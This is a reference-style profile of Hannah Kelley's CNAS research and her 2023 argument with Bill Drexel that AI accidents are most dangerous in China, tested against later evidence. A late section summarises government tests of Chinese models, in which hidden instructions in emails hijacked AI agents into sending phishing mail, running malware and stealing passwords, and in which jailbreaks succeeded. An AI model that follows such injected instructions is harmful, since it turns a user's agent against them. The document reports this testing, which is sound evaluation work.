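# Hannah Kelley: work on technology and national security at CNAS and after

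## Education and early work at CNAS

Hannah Kelley is an American policy researcher who works on technology and national security. She spent her early career at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that studies US defence and foreign policy, first as a research assistant and then as a research associate. People who follow AI policy know her mostly for a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, written with her colleague Bill Drexel, on the danger of AI accidents in China. Most of her other work concerns biotechnology and industrial policy, or government action to strengthen chosen industries, for example through subsidies, research funding or trade rules. After CNAS, she moved to a congressional commission on biotechnology. Her CNAS staff biography, *Hannah Kelley*, lists The Wall Street Journal, CBS News, The Straits Times and Voice of America among the outlets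 that have cited her commentary.

Kelley earned a bachelor of arts in international affairs and a master of international policy from the University of Georgia's School of Public and International Affairs.

Kelley held three internships before joining CNAS. At the Atlanta office of the US Commercial Service, the Department of Commerce agency that helps American firms sell abroad, she supported export compliance in the south-eastern states and did market research. At the Atlanta office of the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, she worked directly with families of refugees and people granted asylum. She then interned at the United Nations mission of the Holy See, the governing authority of the Catholic Church, which is a non-voting observer at the UN. She followed Security Council meetings and, according to an earlier CNAS biography, wrote reports for the Vatican's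 central offices in Rome. Her subjects were nuclear nonproliferation, the use of information technology in peacekeeping missions, and events in Afghanistan, Haiti and Yemen. She also covered data problems in autonomous weapons, which seems to be the closest she came to working on AI before CNAS.

### The think tank and her place in it

The CNAS technology program aims to help American and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage" the competition with China over important new technologies, including AI, biotechnology, communications infrastructure and quantum information science, according to CNAS's *Technology & National Security*. Kelley's work there rests on the premise that this competition exists and that the United States should come out ahead. Readers who reject that premise will find her descriptions of particular problems more useful than her recommendations.

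Some of CNAS's money comes from the government it advises. CNAS's *U.S. National Industrial Policy Strategy* acknowledges that an Air Force office, the Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis, paid for part of the industrial policy project on which Kelley worked. The Air Force has an interest in whether industry is seen as important to defence. Schmidt Futures, a private philanthropy, supported a CNAS working group on export controls, which are government limits on selling or supplying goods, software or services abroad. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) sets out its safeguards: CNAS keeps sole editorial control, names its donors every year and does not lobby. It also takes no institutional positions, so its reports give only their authors' views.

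Research assistants at think tanks are junior staff who usually gather evidence and draft under a senior author. The title page of an older CNAS report lists senior staff first and then, after the word "with", associate fellows, research associates and research assistants. Megan Lamberth, listed there as a research assistant, was an associate fellow by 2022 and wrote reports with Kelley.

Neither of Kelley's biographies says when she started at CNAS. The earliest firm date for her there is 24 May 2022, when CNAS (2022) announced the report *Reboot* and named her among its authors as a research assistant. She had probably joined some time before, since reports of that kind take months to write. CNAS's *The Tangled Web We Wove* (2022), the program's previous big report, on supply chains, was released on 10 March and lists Lamberth, Martijn Rasser, Ryan Johnson and Henry Wu as its authors, but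 not Kelley. She may not have joined yet, or may only have been busy with something else.

### *Reboot* and the case for industrial policy

Kelley wrote CNAS's *Reboot* (2022) with Lamberth, Johnson (a former intern), and Rasser, who then directed the technology program. For decades the US government mostly left the economy to private firms, which built a global trading system. *Reboot* argues that this approach worked against the Soviet Union during the Cold War because the Soviet economy was outside that system and could gain little from it. China is inside it, so standing back and letting trade grow no longer favours the United States over its main rival as it once did.

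Rasser, Lamberth, Kelley and Johnson do not blame companies for failing to correct the problem themselves. Businesses maximised profit and moved production abroad because the rules rewarded it. Tax law and market-invested retirement plans favoured quick returns to shareholders over expensive long-term spending on factories and equipment. Government, meanwhile, came to rely on the private sector for new technology, and research shifted from risky basic science towards applied work with surer returns. The pandemic then exposed fragile supply chains, and the sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed how fast governments could act together when they chose to. The four conclude that companies will not supply everything the country needs on their own, and that only a government can take or prompt some steps.

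Economists would recognise part of this as market failure. A firm that pays for basic research cannot capture all the benefit, so it does too little. Similarly, a company that buys from the cheapest foreign supplier saves money, but the whole country suffers if that supplier cuts it off in a crisis. The paper calls for government to engage with industry "within the confines of free market principles" and says outright that it is not proposing a radical overhaul of the economy.

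Their framework has six actions, which draw on American history and on the past industrial policies of Japan, Taiwan and Singapore.

1. Issue a clarion call. President Biden should explain what winning the competition with China would mean, so that the public has something more concrete to support than an abstract "China challenge".
2. Analyse successes. A government-wide task force should choose measures of progress, and Congress should require and fund continuing research on how the policies perform.
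3. Align government and industry. The administration and Congress should fund new research and development in priority fields, with public-private partnerships at the centre.
4. Create authorities to adjust policies. A deputy national security advisor for technology competition, with a staff, should act as the government's senior strategist and help it change course when conditions change.
5. Accept and mitigate risk. Government should back research that may well fail.
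6. Leverage allies. The United States rarely holds every piece of a supply chain and needs its allies to follow the same rules, so it should train a large corps of technology diplomats.

The fifth action requires the biggest change in habits, because leaders must "embrace risk, tolerate failure, and trust the process." The authors reason that the technologies with the most potential to change an economy or an army are often those with the most work remaining and the greatest unknowns. They cite biotechnology and quantum information science, which are moving quickly and where it is unclear how government would acquire the resulting products. An agency that funds only safe projects will miss these technologies and duplicate what companies already do.

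It is impossible to tell from the report how much of this is Kelley's own thinking, but much of it predates her first known CNAS publication. Rasser and Lamberth had proposed a national technology strategy in January 2021. The idea of a deputy national security advisor came from another CNAS paper that Loren DeJonge Schulman and Ainikki Riikonen published that April. *Reboot* is best read as a position Kelley put her name to and as work through which she learned the subject.

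The standard economic objection is that officials lack both the knowledge and the incentive to choose well. An investor who backs the wrong company loses money and stops, whereas an official spends public money, the company lobbies for more, and the program continues. A call to tolerate failure makes this harder to police, because any disappointing result can be defended as a reasonable risk. Security arguments add to the difficulty. Three years after *Reboot*, Brookings (2025) found federal agencies and industry groups of almost every kind asking for more economic activity to count as "national security". Its analysts accepted that the requests reflected real vulnerabilities, but thought the habit made it hard for policymakers to set priorities. *Reboot* is open to the same criticism. It describes economic competitiveness and security as "increasingly indistinguishable", and if that is so,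 it is hard to see which industry would not qualify.

Their answer is mainly in the second and fourth actions. Government should tolerate the failure of individual research projects while it measures the policy as a whole and changes what does not work. They also planned follow-up reports on only biotechnology, semiconductors and green technologies, which suggests some sense of priority. The answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a task force that did not yet exist would have to pick the right measures, and somebody would then have to shut down programs with supporters in Congress.

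Two of Kelley's colleagues, Emily Kilcrease and Emily Jin, took the problem further in CNAS's *Rebuild* (September 2022), which she did not co-write. They divided industrial policy into three types: defensive measures against harm from foreign economic actors, proactive support for particular technologies and sectors, and emergency measures for crises. They asked for published strategies for each sector, better quantitative analysis, formal oversight and agreed good practice for subsidies. They also wanted the United States and its allies to stop outbidding one another with subsidies, a cost that a purely national policy would tend to increase. These proposals are more practical checks on waste than a general promise to measure results.

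### Articles on chips, surveillance and AI abroad

Kelley has also written for magazines and journals. Besides *Foreign Affairs*, CNAS lists POLITICO Magazine, The Diplomat and the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

*New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* is the best evidence of how Kelley argues on her own, since she is its only author. It appeared in The Diplomat, a magazine about the Asia-Pacific, on 29 November 2022, seven weeks after the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making them. Kelley wrote about how the rule could affect Chinese surveillance, while most analysts discussed its effect on Chinese weapons.

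Kelley argues that cutting off China's supply of advanced chips should limit its surveillance abuses, because the chips power the AI systems and supercomputers it uses to process personal data on a huge scale. The state combines data from phone trackers, biometric markers, and shopping and travel records to follow minorities and dissidents. Her main example is the compulsory collection of DNA, which Chinese police have carried out across the Tibet Autonomous Region since 2016, taking samples from children as young as five. Similar collection had long been under way in Xinjiang, home of the Uyghurs. The authorities link the samples to religious affiliation, social media activity and housing records.

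But the United States cannot do this alone, because Japan and the Netherlands also make the tools that chip factories need. If they filled the gap, Kelley wrote, American controls would remain "a navigable inconvenience" for China. She argued that both governments should stop supplying the means for practices they had condemned. Japan's lower house had passed a near-unanimous resolution on human rights in February 2022, and the Dutch parliament had been the first in Europe to call the treatment of the Uyghurs a genocide. In October, both countries had voted for a debate on Xinjiang at the UN Human Rights Council, which the council rejected. Both had also signed a joint statement against invasive surveillance there. Kelley could also point to an incentive, since Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had confirmed that countries with similar rules would be exempted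 from the American ones.

The part about allies held up well. By late January 2023 The Wall Street Journal was reporting that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to limit exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Nothing suggests that Kelley's article brought this about, and the United States made its case to allies on other grounds. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, and Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, both described national security as the main purpose of the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does, however, list protecting human rights among the aims of such controls.

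The link between chips and surveillance is weaker. Kelley doesn't estimate how much of China's data processing needs chips advanced enough to fall under the rule. Storing DNA profiles and matching them against housing records may not need such chips, and China could keep using the hardware it already had. The controls might slow the most demanding kinds of AI surveillance without affecting the cruder kinds, including the compulsory sampling.

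In April 2023, Rasser, who had left CNAS for the company Datenna, testified to a congressional commission on export controls and investment screening. He thanked Kelley as one of nine people whose ideas his testimony reflected (Rasser 2023). She returned to cooperation with allies in a later CNAS report on the United States, Japan and South Korea, written with Lisa Curtis and Evan Wright.

Kelley and Drexel published *Behind China's Plans to Build AI for the World* in POLITICO Magazine on 30 November 2023. That autumn, Western governments were working on rules for AI. Biden had signed an executive order, and Britain had hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley declaration on AI safety. *Behind China's Plans to Build AI for the World* argued that China was instead working with allies and client states to build AI systems and the infrastructure under them. This could give China a lead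 while the West discussed rules, and could create global risks if those systems spread. Drexel and Kelley wanted the United States to respond by helping other countries get the education, tools and infrastructure to start their own AI efforts.

The remedy here is to give third countries an alternative to Chinese technology, whereas the one in The Diplomat was to deny China an input. Providing an alternative costs more and takes longer. The contrast between a West that writes rules and a China that builds is also less sharp than it sounds, because China had signed the Bletchley declaration too.

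## The 2023 argument that AI accidents are most dangerous in China

Drexel and Kelley published *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* in Foreign Affairs on 30 May 2023, six months before their POLITICO piece. They argued that the danger of AI accidents, meaning unintended harm from AI systems rather than deliberate misuse, is "most severe in China" and that the United States should treat it as a priority.

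Bill Drexel was then an associate fellow at CNAS, while Kelley was still a research assistant. According to CNAS's *Bill Drexel*, he had worked for the UN's migration agency and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and had done investigative research in Xinjiang. He is now a senior fellow at another Washington think tank, where he works on US relations with India and AI competition with China, according to Hudson Institute's *Bill Drexel*. AI and China were his specialities more than hers, and his name comes first on the article, but the shared byline doesn't show who wrote which part. It is easier to tell them apart in an August 2023 interview with Joe Webster, who edits a newsletter called the China-Russia Report, because Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* marks each speaker.

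### Accidents as a danger of their own

Drexel and Kelley start with the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet power station. It was the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War, although people at the time mostly feared nuclear war. A flawed reactor design and a series of operator errors caused it, and the authorities then handled it badly. According to the article, the plant released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb, and estimates of premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands. Drexel and Kelley infer that an arms race can draw attention away from simple safety failures in a new technology.

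They think the same could happen with AI. The public debate in 2023 was largely about autonomous weapons and superhuman intelligence. Drexel and Kelley take autonomous weapons seriously but set superhuman intelligence aside, because they think engineers could cause a disaster by mistake much sooner, for instance by helping to create a new pathogen or by disabling a power grid. An earlier CNAS commentary, *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), had already urged both countries to reduce the threat from AI accidents. Drexel and Kelley added the claim that this threat is greatest in China.

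They give three main examples of what could go wrong. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms temporarily wiped a trillion dollars off the value of stocks in minutes. In 2022, drug researchers reported that their AI had produced 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in less than six hours. In 2017, Russia launched the NotPetya cyberattack against Ukraine, which spread to computers around the world.

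Only the flash crash was an accident from start to finish, and it happened on American markets. The drug researchers set their software to look for toxic molecules on purpose, so their work is worrying evidence about misuse rather than accidents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes it as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof, so the result was a list of candidates on a computer. NotPetya was an attack, but it spread well beyond its target, which is closer to what Drexel and Kelley have in mind. None of the three examples involves China, so Drexel and Kelley's case about China depends on how the country has handled other technologies.

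### Disaster amnesia and Chinese optimism

The article's most original idea is what Drexel and Kelley call disaster amnesia, in which a public fails to learn from disasters because the state suppresses news and memory of them. They argue that a bad accident in the United States gets heavy coverage and legislators respond. Their example is Ohio, where lawmakers were working on new safety rules after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in February 2023. In China, the party restricts coverage and falsifies death tolls, so the public can't demand change and businesses that neglect safety rarely face consequences.

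Some Chinese scandals did become public, including poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011. Drexel and Kelley argue that even then the government found scapegoats, announced reforms that had limited effect, and buried the wrecked train. They expect even fewer scandals to become public now that Xi Jinping has tightened control of the media.

They see the result in public opinion, where only 35 percent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with nearly four in five Chinese, the highest share of any country in the survey. The numbers are right, but Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the question was about "products and services" using AI and their "drawbacks", which could be as minor as an irritating chatbot. Ipsos also warned that its online samples in China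 and several other countries tended to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

The answers from other countries are a bigger problem for the argument.

| Country | Say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Say AI products make them nervous |
|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 30% |
| Saudi Arabia | 76% | 51% |
| India | 71% | 53% |
| Peru | 70% | 35% |
| Russia | 53% | 28% |
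| Japan | 42% | 20% |
| United States | 35% | 52% |
| France | 31% | 32% |

Russians are less optimistic about AI than Indians or Peruvians, whose press is freer, and are almost exactly at the 28-country average of 52 percent. If censorship were the main cause of optimism, Russians should be much more optimistic than both. Ipsos gave a simpler explanation in a headline: *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development*. Drexel and Kelley partly accept this when they write that China escaped poverty at the same time as its technology advanced. Censorship may still contribute, but the survey can't show how much.

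It also can't show how Chinese laboratories behave. For the American side, Drexel and Kelley mention surveys of engineers at AI labs and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton, a pioneer of the field, wanted scientists to stop scaling up AI until they knew whether they could control it. For the Chinese side, they rely on a remark by Kai-Fu Lee, a technology executive, that his government accepts risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". One executive's praise for his government is weak evidence about safety testing. Kelley was more careful in Webster's interview, where she said that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous. She was worried about the loose safety culture and suppressed memory behind that optimism.

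### The gene-editing case and the nuclear tests

Drexel and Kelley's main example of this attitude is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies. He had secretly altered embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, but this probably did not work. According to the article, he expected praise in China and got it at first, but outrage abroad then forced the government to turn against him. He returned to research after prison, and new laws left loopholes for similar experiments.

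Despite the early praise, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the work the day after the news broke. A court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then amended its civil and criminal law to prohibit implanting edited embryos, as Zou, Li and Tao (2025) describe in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. The criminal amendment took effect in March 2021, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, so it was already law when Drexel and Kelley wrote. Zou and colleagues also counted Chinese academic articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing, and found fewer than ten in 2015, 205 in 2019 and still more than 150 in 2023.

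This doesn't look much like amnesia. Zou and colleagues do find weaknesses, such as agencies with overlapping duties and little public involvement. But *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* points out that many countries tighten their rules after a scandal, and Drexel and Kelley praise roughly the same response in Ohio. In Drexel and Kelley's defence, the whole world knew about He Jiankui within days, so we can't learn much from his case about accidents that the state manages to hide.

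China's nuclear tests are a better example of hiding, but the death toll Drexel and Kelley give is doubtful. They state as fact that at least 40 tests between 1964 and 1996 led to nearly 200,000 premature deaths. The figure matches an estimate of 194,000 by Jun Takada, a physicist at Sapporo Medical University in Japan. Scientific American's *Did China's Nuclear Tests Kill Thousands and Doom Future Generations?* reports that China did not let Takada in, so he built a computer model from Soviet records of the explosions and winds and radiation readings from neighbouring Kazakhstan. He then extrapolated to Xinjiang using its population density. Takada calls the result a conservative minimum.

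Makhijani and Ruff (2022) wrote *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing* for a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to play down the harm, yet they give no death toll. They found no official health studies. In cities 400 to 800 kilometres downwind, the average reported dose from external radiation was 0.044 millisieverts, far less than people receive from natural sources in a year. Takada's estimate is for deaths from acute exposure, which usually require a dose of thousands of millisieverts. These readings don't disprove his figure, because people nearer the site may have received much more and researchers had not investigated some of the groups most at risk. The real number is unknown, and the article should have presented 200,000 as one contested estimate.

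The missing data do support Drexel and Kelley's broader point. Enver Tohti, a doctor from Xinjiang, told Scientific American that superiors had warned doctors against researching the link between the tests and cancer. However, fallout from a deliberate open-air explosion is hardly an accident, and democracies caused it too. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) reports an estimate by the economist Keith Meyers that American tests caused between 340,000 and 690,000 deaths in the United States. Meyers also used statistical modelling, and he made his estimate decades after the tests.

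### Ambition and cover-ups

Besides this public attitude, Drexel and Kelley point to the government's ambition to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. They cite tens of billions of dollars in annual investment and nearly 30 percent of AI journal citations in 2021, twice the American share. These figures show that China is good at AI research and wants to be better, but not that it is careless.

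The article links the two with a general claim that a rising power takes more risks than an established one, but offers no evidence for it. Leaders can also rush. Three months earlier, another CNAS commentary, *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), gave Microsoft's and Google's "hasty deployment" of chatbots as its example of moving too quickly.

Drexel and Kelley's historical examples of reckless haste include the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivise farms and speed up steel production, which led to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people. That campaign is a poor model for an engineering mistake in a laboratory because it was a policy forced on a whole country. China's rush into the commercial satellite business in the 1990s is a smaller but closer comparison. In 1996, a Chinese rocket hit a town and killed an unknown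 number of people.

The argument is strongest on how officials respond after something goes wrong. Local officials in China risk their careers if they report bad news, so they hide it, and their superiors learn about the problem when it is already much larger. During the SARS outbreak that began in 2002, the government concealed the disease for about four months. SARS eventually infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. The first recorded case of COVID-19 was in December 2019, but China did not acknowledge the risk of spread between people until 20 January 2020, when seven million people had already left Wuhan. The authorities also harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to warn others.

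Drexel and Kelley also say that at least one million people contracted HIV in the 1990s from selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while officials suppressed the evidence. Dou, Chen and colleagues found 37,084 infected donors in the national databases in *HIV-Infected Former Plasma Donors in Rural Central China* (2010). Their count leaves out transfusion patients and donors who died before the mass screening of 2004, so the true total must be higher, but one million is 27 times their figure. Several of these researchers worked for Chinese health agencies, and they credit the government with closing the collection stations quickly once it knew. Even by their count, tens of thousands of poor farmers caught HIV, mostly in the early and middle 1990s, and the great majority did not get a confirmed diagnosis until 2004.

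The article reports that after SARS, the Chinese government spent $850 million on public health measures intended to prevent another cover-up, but officials still hid the next disaster. Since the government had remembered SARS, a better explanation than amnesia seems to be that neither memory nor spending changed what officials gain and lose by telling the truth.

How far this applies to AI depends on the accident. If an AI system helped somebody create a dangerous pathogen by mistake, the first weeks would matter as they did in Wuhan, and concealment could be disastrous. But the flash crash was over in minutes, too quickly for anyone to cover it up or for an honest official's report to stop it. A failure that spreads through the internet would also be visible abroad, whatever Beijing said.

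### Is the danger greatest in China?

Drexel and Kelley answer two objections. One is that China has been comparatively willing to regulate AI. They reply that much of its legislation aims only to keep companies obedient and competitive, and to suppress information that threatens the regime. They may be right about the motive, but a rule written for political control can still let officials stop an unsafe product. A government this concerned with stability also has reason to fear a system it can't control. Sheehan (2024) reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities by August 2024.

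The other objection is that China lags behind the United States, so the most capable and therefore riskiest systems are American. Drexel and Kelley reply that advanced models are easy to steal or copy, that people can remove their safety features, and that Chinese companies are very good at adapting other people's inventions. These claims are plausible, but people in any country can modify a copied model. The reply therefore shows that a country that lags behind can still be at risk, but not that China is more dangerous than the country that built the original model.

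They also admit that the United States "confronts a high risk of costly failures" because it leads in developing new capabilities. This matters more than they allow, because the number of disasters a country should expect depends on both how many serious accidents it has and what share of them become disasters. Suppose that over some period American labs had 30 serious accidents, of which one in ten became a disaster, and Chinese labs had 10, of which one in five did. The United States would have three disasters and China two, even though China handled its accidents worse.

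Those numbers are invented, and the real ones could favour either country. Nearly all the good evidence in the article concerns the share of accidents that get out of hand. Drexel and Kelley make a reasonable case that a given accident would be worse in China, but they don't establish that the overall danger is greater there, because they never compare how often accidents would happen. Their choice of historical examples doesn't settle the question either. They draw on disasters "from Chernobyl to COVID" to conclude that the most acute risks come from authoritarian states, but the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, happened in democratic India at a plant run by an American company's subsidiary.

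### What they wanted done

Drexel and Kelley propose that industry and government restrict the flow of easily weaponized AI research to China, including through joint ventures and Chinese investment. They want American diplomats to promote global safety standards. They also say the United States should work with other countries to watch for safety problems in advanced AI labs worldwide and prepare plans for failures that cross borders. The United States, they note, already monitors Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations for accidents. They recommend that American companies and the government improve their own safety work as well.

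These measures would mostly limit the damage from a Chinese accident rather than prevent one, since outsiders can do little about censorship or the careers of local officials. Monitoring would be harder than the precedents suggest, because instruments in other countries can detect radioactive material from a reactor leak, whereas a dangerous test of an AI model may look like ordinary work in a data centre. Within months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Drexel and Kelley don't suggest a similar agreement for AI, though it would address the cover-ups that worry them most.

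In Webster's interview, the two emphasized different remedies. Drexel supported international norms but did not expect China to follow them without solid verification, which he thought might come too late. So he wanted ways to monitor dangerous developments in Chinese labs. He also saw the American restrictions on chips as a step towards keeping China from obtaining the most dangerous capabilities, though he added that "nothing's foolproof". Drexel later returned to AI disasters in a longer CNAS report, *Catalyzing Crisis*.

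Kelley, by then a research associate, was more pessimistic about China. She thought hard lessons had made the United States warier of technology, but she did not expect the same change in China soon because its media don't report such lessons. Few people there were speaking publicly about AI's dangers, and whistleblowers had essentially no protection. She questioned whether China's support for international standards was "all for show", since its conduct at home suggested other priorities. Drexel was less sure. He said it was unclear how much influence Chinese writers on AI safety had, and how much of China's talk about regulation was projection.

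Kelley's suspicion is fair, but it needs a test. If opposing standards proves that China is reckless and supporting them proves that it is pretending, nothing China does could count in its favour. Her comparison with China's conduct at home suggests possible tests, such as whether Chinese regulators ever delay a product on safety grounds or publish an account of an accident.

She wanted democracies to set the norms for AI. Even if China ignored them, she argued, other countries would have "something concrete to weigh behaviors against". She also wanted the United States and its allies to pool talent and research, and to share what they learn from their own mistakes. Her argument in The Diplomat had also relied on allies acting together. But China, where by her own account the norms are needed most, would have less reason to accept them if it had no part in writing them.

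## How the argument about China compares with later evidence

Drexel returned to the subject a year later with another colleague, Caleb Withers, in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS primer for national security officials. The primer distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones by how well states could cope. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or badly managed. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Drexel and Withers want officials to focus on catastrophes, which they consider nearer and less speculative.

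The claim about China is almost unchanged. Drexel and Withers call the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk. They again cite haste, mismanaged crises and censorship, but their summary omits public optimism, a prominent reason in 2023.

They also concede that the AI systems of 2024 had not yet changed the risk of catastrophe much in any one field, at least not obviously. Many of the dangers they list, such as operators trusting automation too much or companies rushing to beat a competitor, could arise anywhere. Some of these dangers increase as systems become more powerful, and the most powerful systems in 2024 were American.

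Kelley is not an author of *Catalyzing Crisis*. Her POLITICO article with Drexel touched on the risks of Chinese AI spreading abroad, but she doesn't seem to have published on AI accidents since 2023. She may have changed her mind about some of what follows.

### Safety advocates in China

Kelley said in an August 2023 interview that few people in China were speaking publicly about AI's dangers, but this was already becoming out of date. In 2021, according to Sheehan, the computer scientist Wen Gao co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. Gao had also led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. In June 2023, a state-backed laboratory in Beijing held a full-day forum on the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

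Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, also spoke about the subject more often that year. In an October 2023 paper, he joined Geoffrey Hinton in warning of large-scale loss of life and possibly human extinction. Sheehan explains that academics like Yao have more say in Chinese policy than their American counterparts have in American policy, because the Americans compete with technology executives for attention.

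In July 2024, a major policy decision by the party leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so statements like this are often ambiguous. But the clause appears near provisions on food, drugs and biosecurity, and a separate section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

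In February 2025, several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* as a coalition of existing universities and state-backed research centres that mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself. Some of its members did, for example by checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear.

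Kelley asked whether China's support for international standards was "all for show". Singer and colleagues give her some support, since they think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. But they also found that the experts involved appear genuinely worried about catastrophe and may be influencing Xi Jinping, even if the government joined those discussions for prestige.

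### Rules without much force

In 2026, China's main AI standards body set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institute extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In July, Chen reported on another state-led benchmark, which covers problems such as data leaks and false answers (*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). The government issued the third version of its AI safety framework in September (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers American researchers warn about.

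Much of this activity doesn't require laboratories to do anything. AI Safety in China reported that the AI clause added to China's Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which cites an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Timely reporting failed with SARS and COVID-19, so this reliance on it is some of the best later evidence for Drexel and Kelley's argument.

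They also said in 2023 that Chinese regulation served political control more than safety, which still seems broadly right. People around Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 told the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, something similar. Its report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describes regulators who concentrate on politically sensitive content and leading laboratories that treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority.

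AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the voluntary safety commitments it signed at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Compliance was also patchy in other countries. DeepSeek, then China's best-known AI developer, did not join a second round of domestic commitments.

### How safe the models are

Tests of the models are better evidence of safety culture than speeches are. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Two of the results concern security.

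- **Hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
- **Jailbreaking.** A user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

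These are large differences, but the tester was not neutral. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary's verdict that "American AI dominates". The evaluators ran downloaded copies of the models, as Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results don't reflect any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service. Both tests also measure resistance to people who mean harm, whereas Drexel and Kelley wrote about accidents. The results suggest that DeepSeek put less work into safety than its American competitors, which fits Drexel and Kelley's argument, but DeepSeek is only one company.

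A model from another Chinese company did better ten months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. However, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

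SaferAI, a nonprofit, got a harsher result. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks on offensive hacking or on biology with possible military uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, an American model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Chinese safeguards were therefore still weaker in mid-2026, though the gap varied by company and test.

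*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The decision was the company's rather than a regulator's, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese developers ignore safety until a disaster forces them to act.

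### Optimism and learning from disasters

Chinese people remained very optimistic about AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a later Ipsos survey, from 2024, in which 83 percent of respondents in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The figure was 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand, so China was still not a special case. Public enthusiasm evidently did not stop officials from worrying, since the party called for oversight of AI safety in 2024.

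The idea of disaster amnesia also has to account for industries in which China became much safer. Officially recorded deaths in coal mines fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 250 in 2020, although output more than doubled. Some mine owners hide deaths, but concealment would have had to grow enormously to explain a fall of more than 95 percent. Chinese airlines, which had a poor safety record in the 1990s, had no major fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022.

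That run ended when a China Eastern jet crashed and killed all 132 people on board. Three years later, the aviation regulator had not published a final report. Drexel and Kelley would predict this secrecy, but the earlier record shows that an industry can learn without telling the public everything. Airlines share aircraft, training and technical standards with the rest of the world, and regulators can punish a carrier in private. AI developers have less to draw on because their field has few agreed standards to import.

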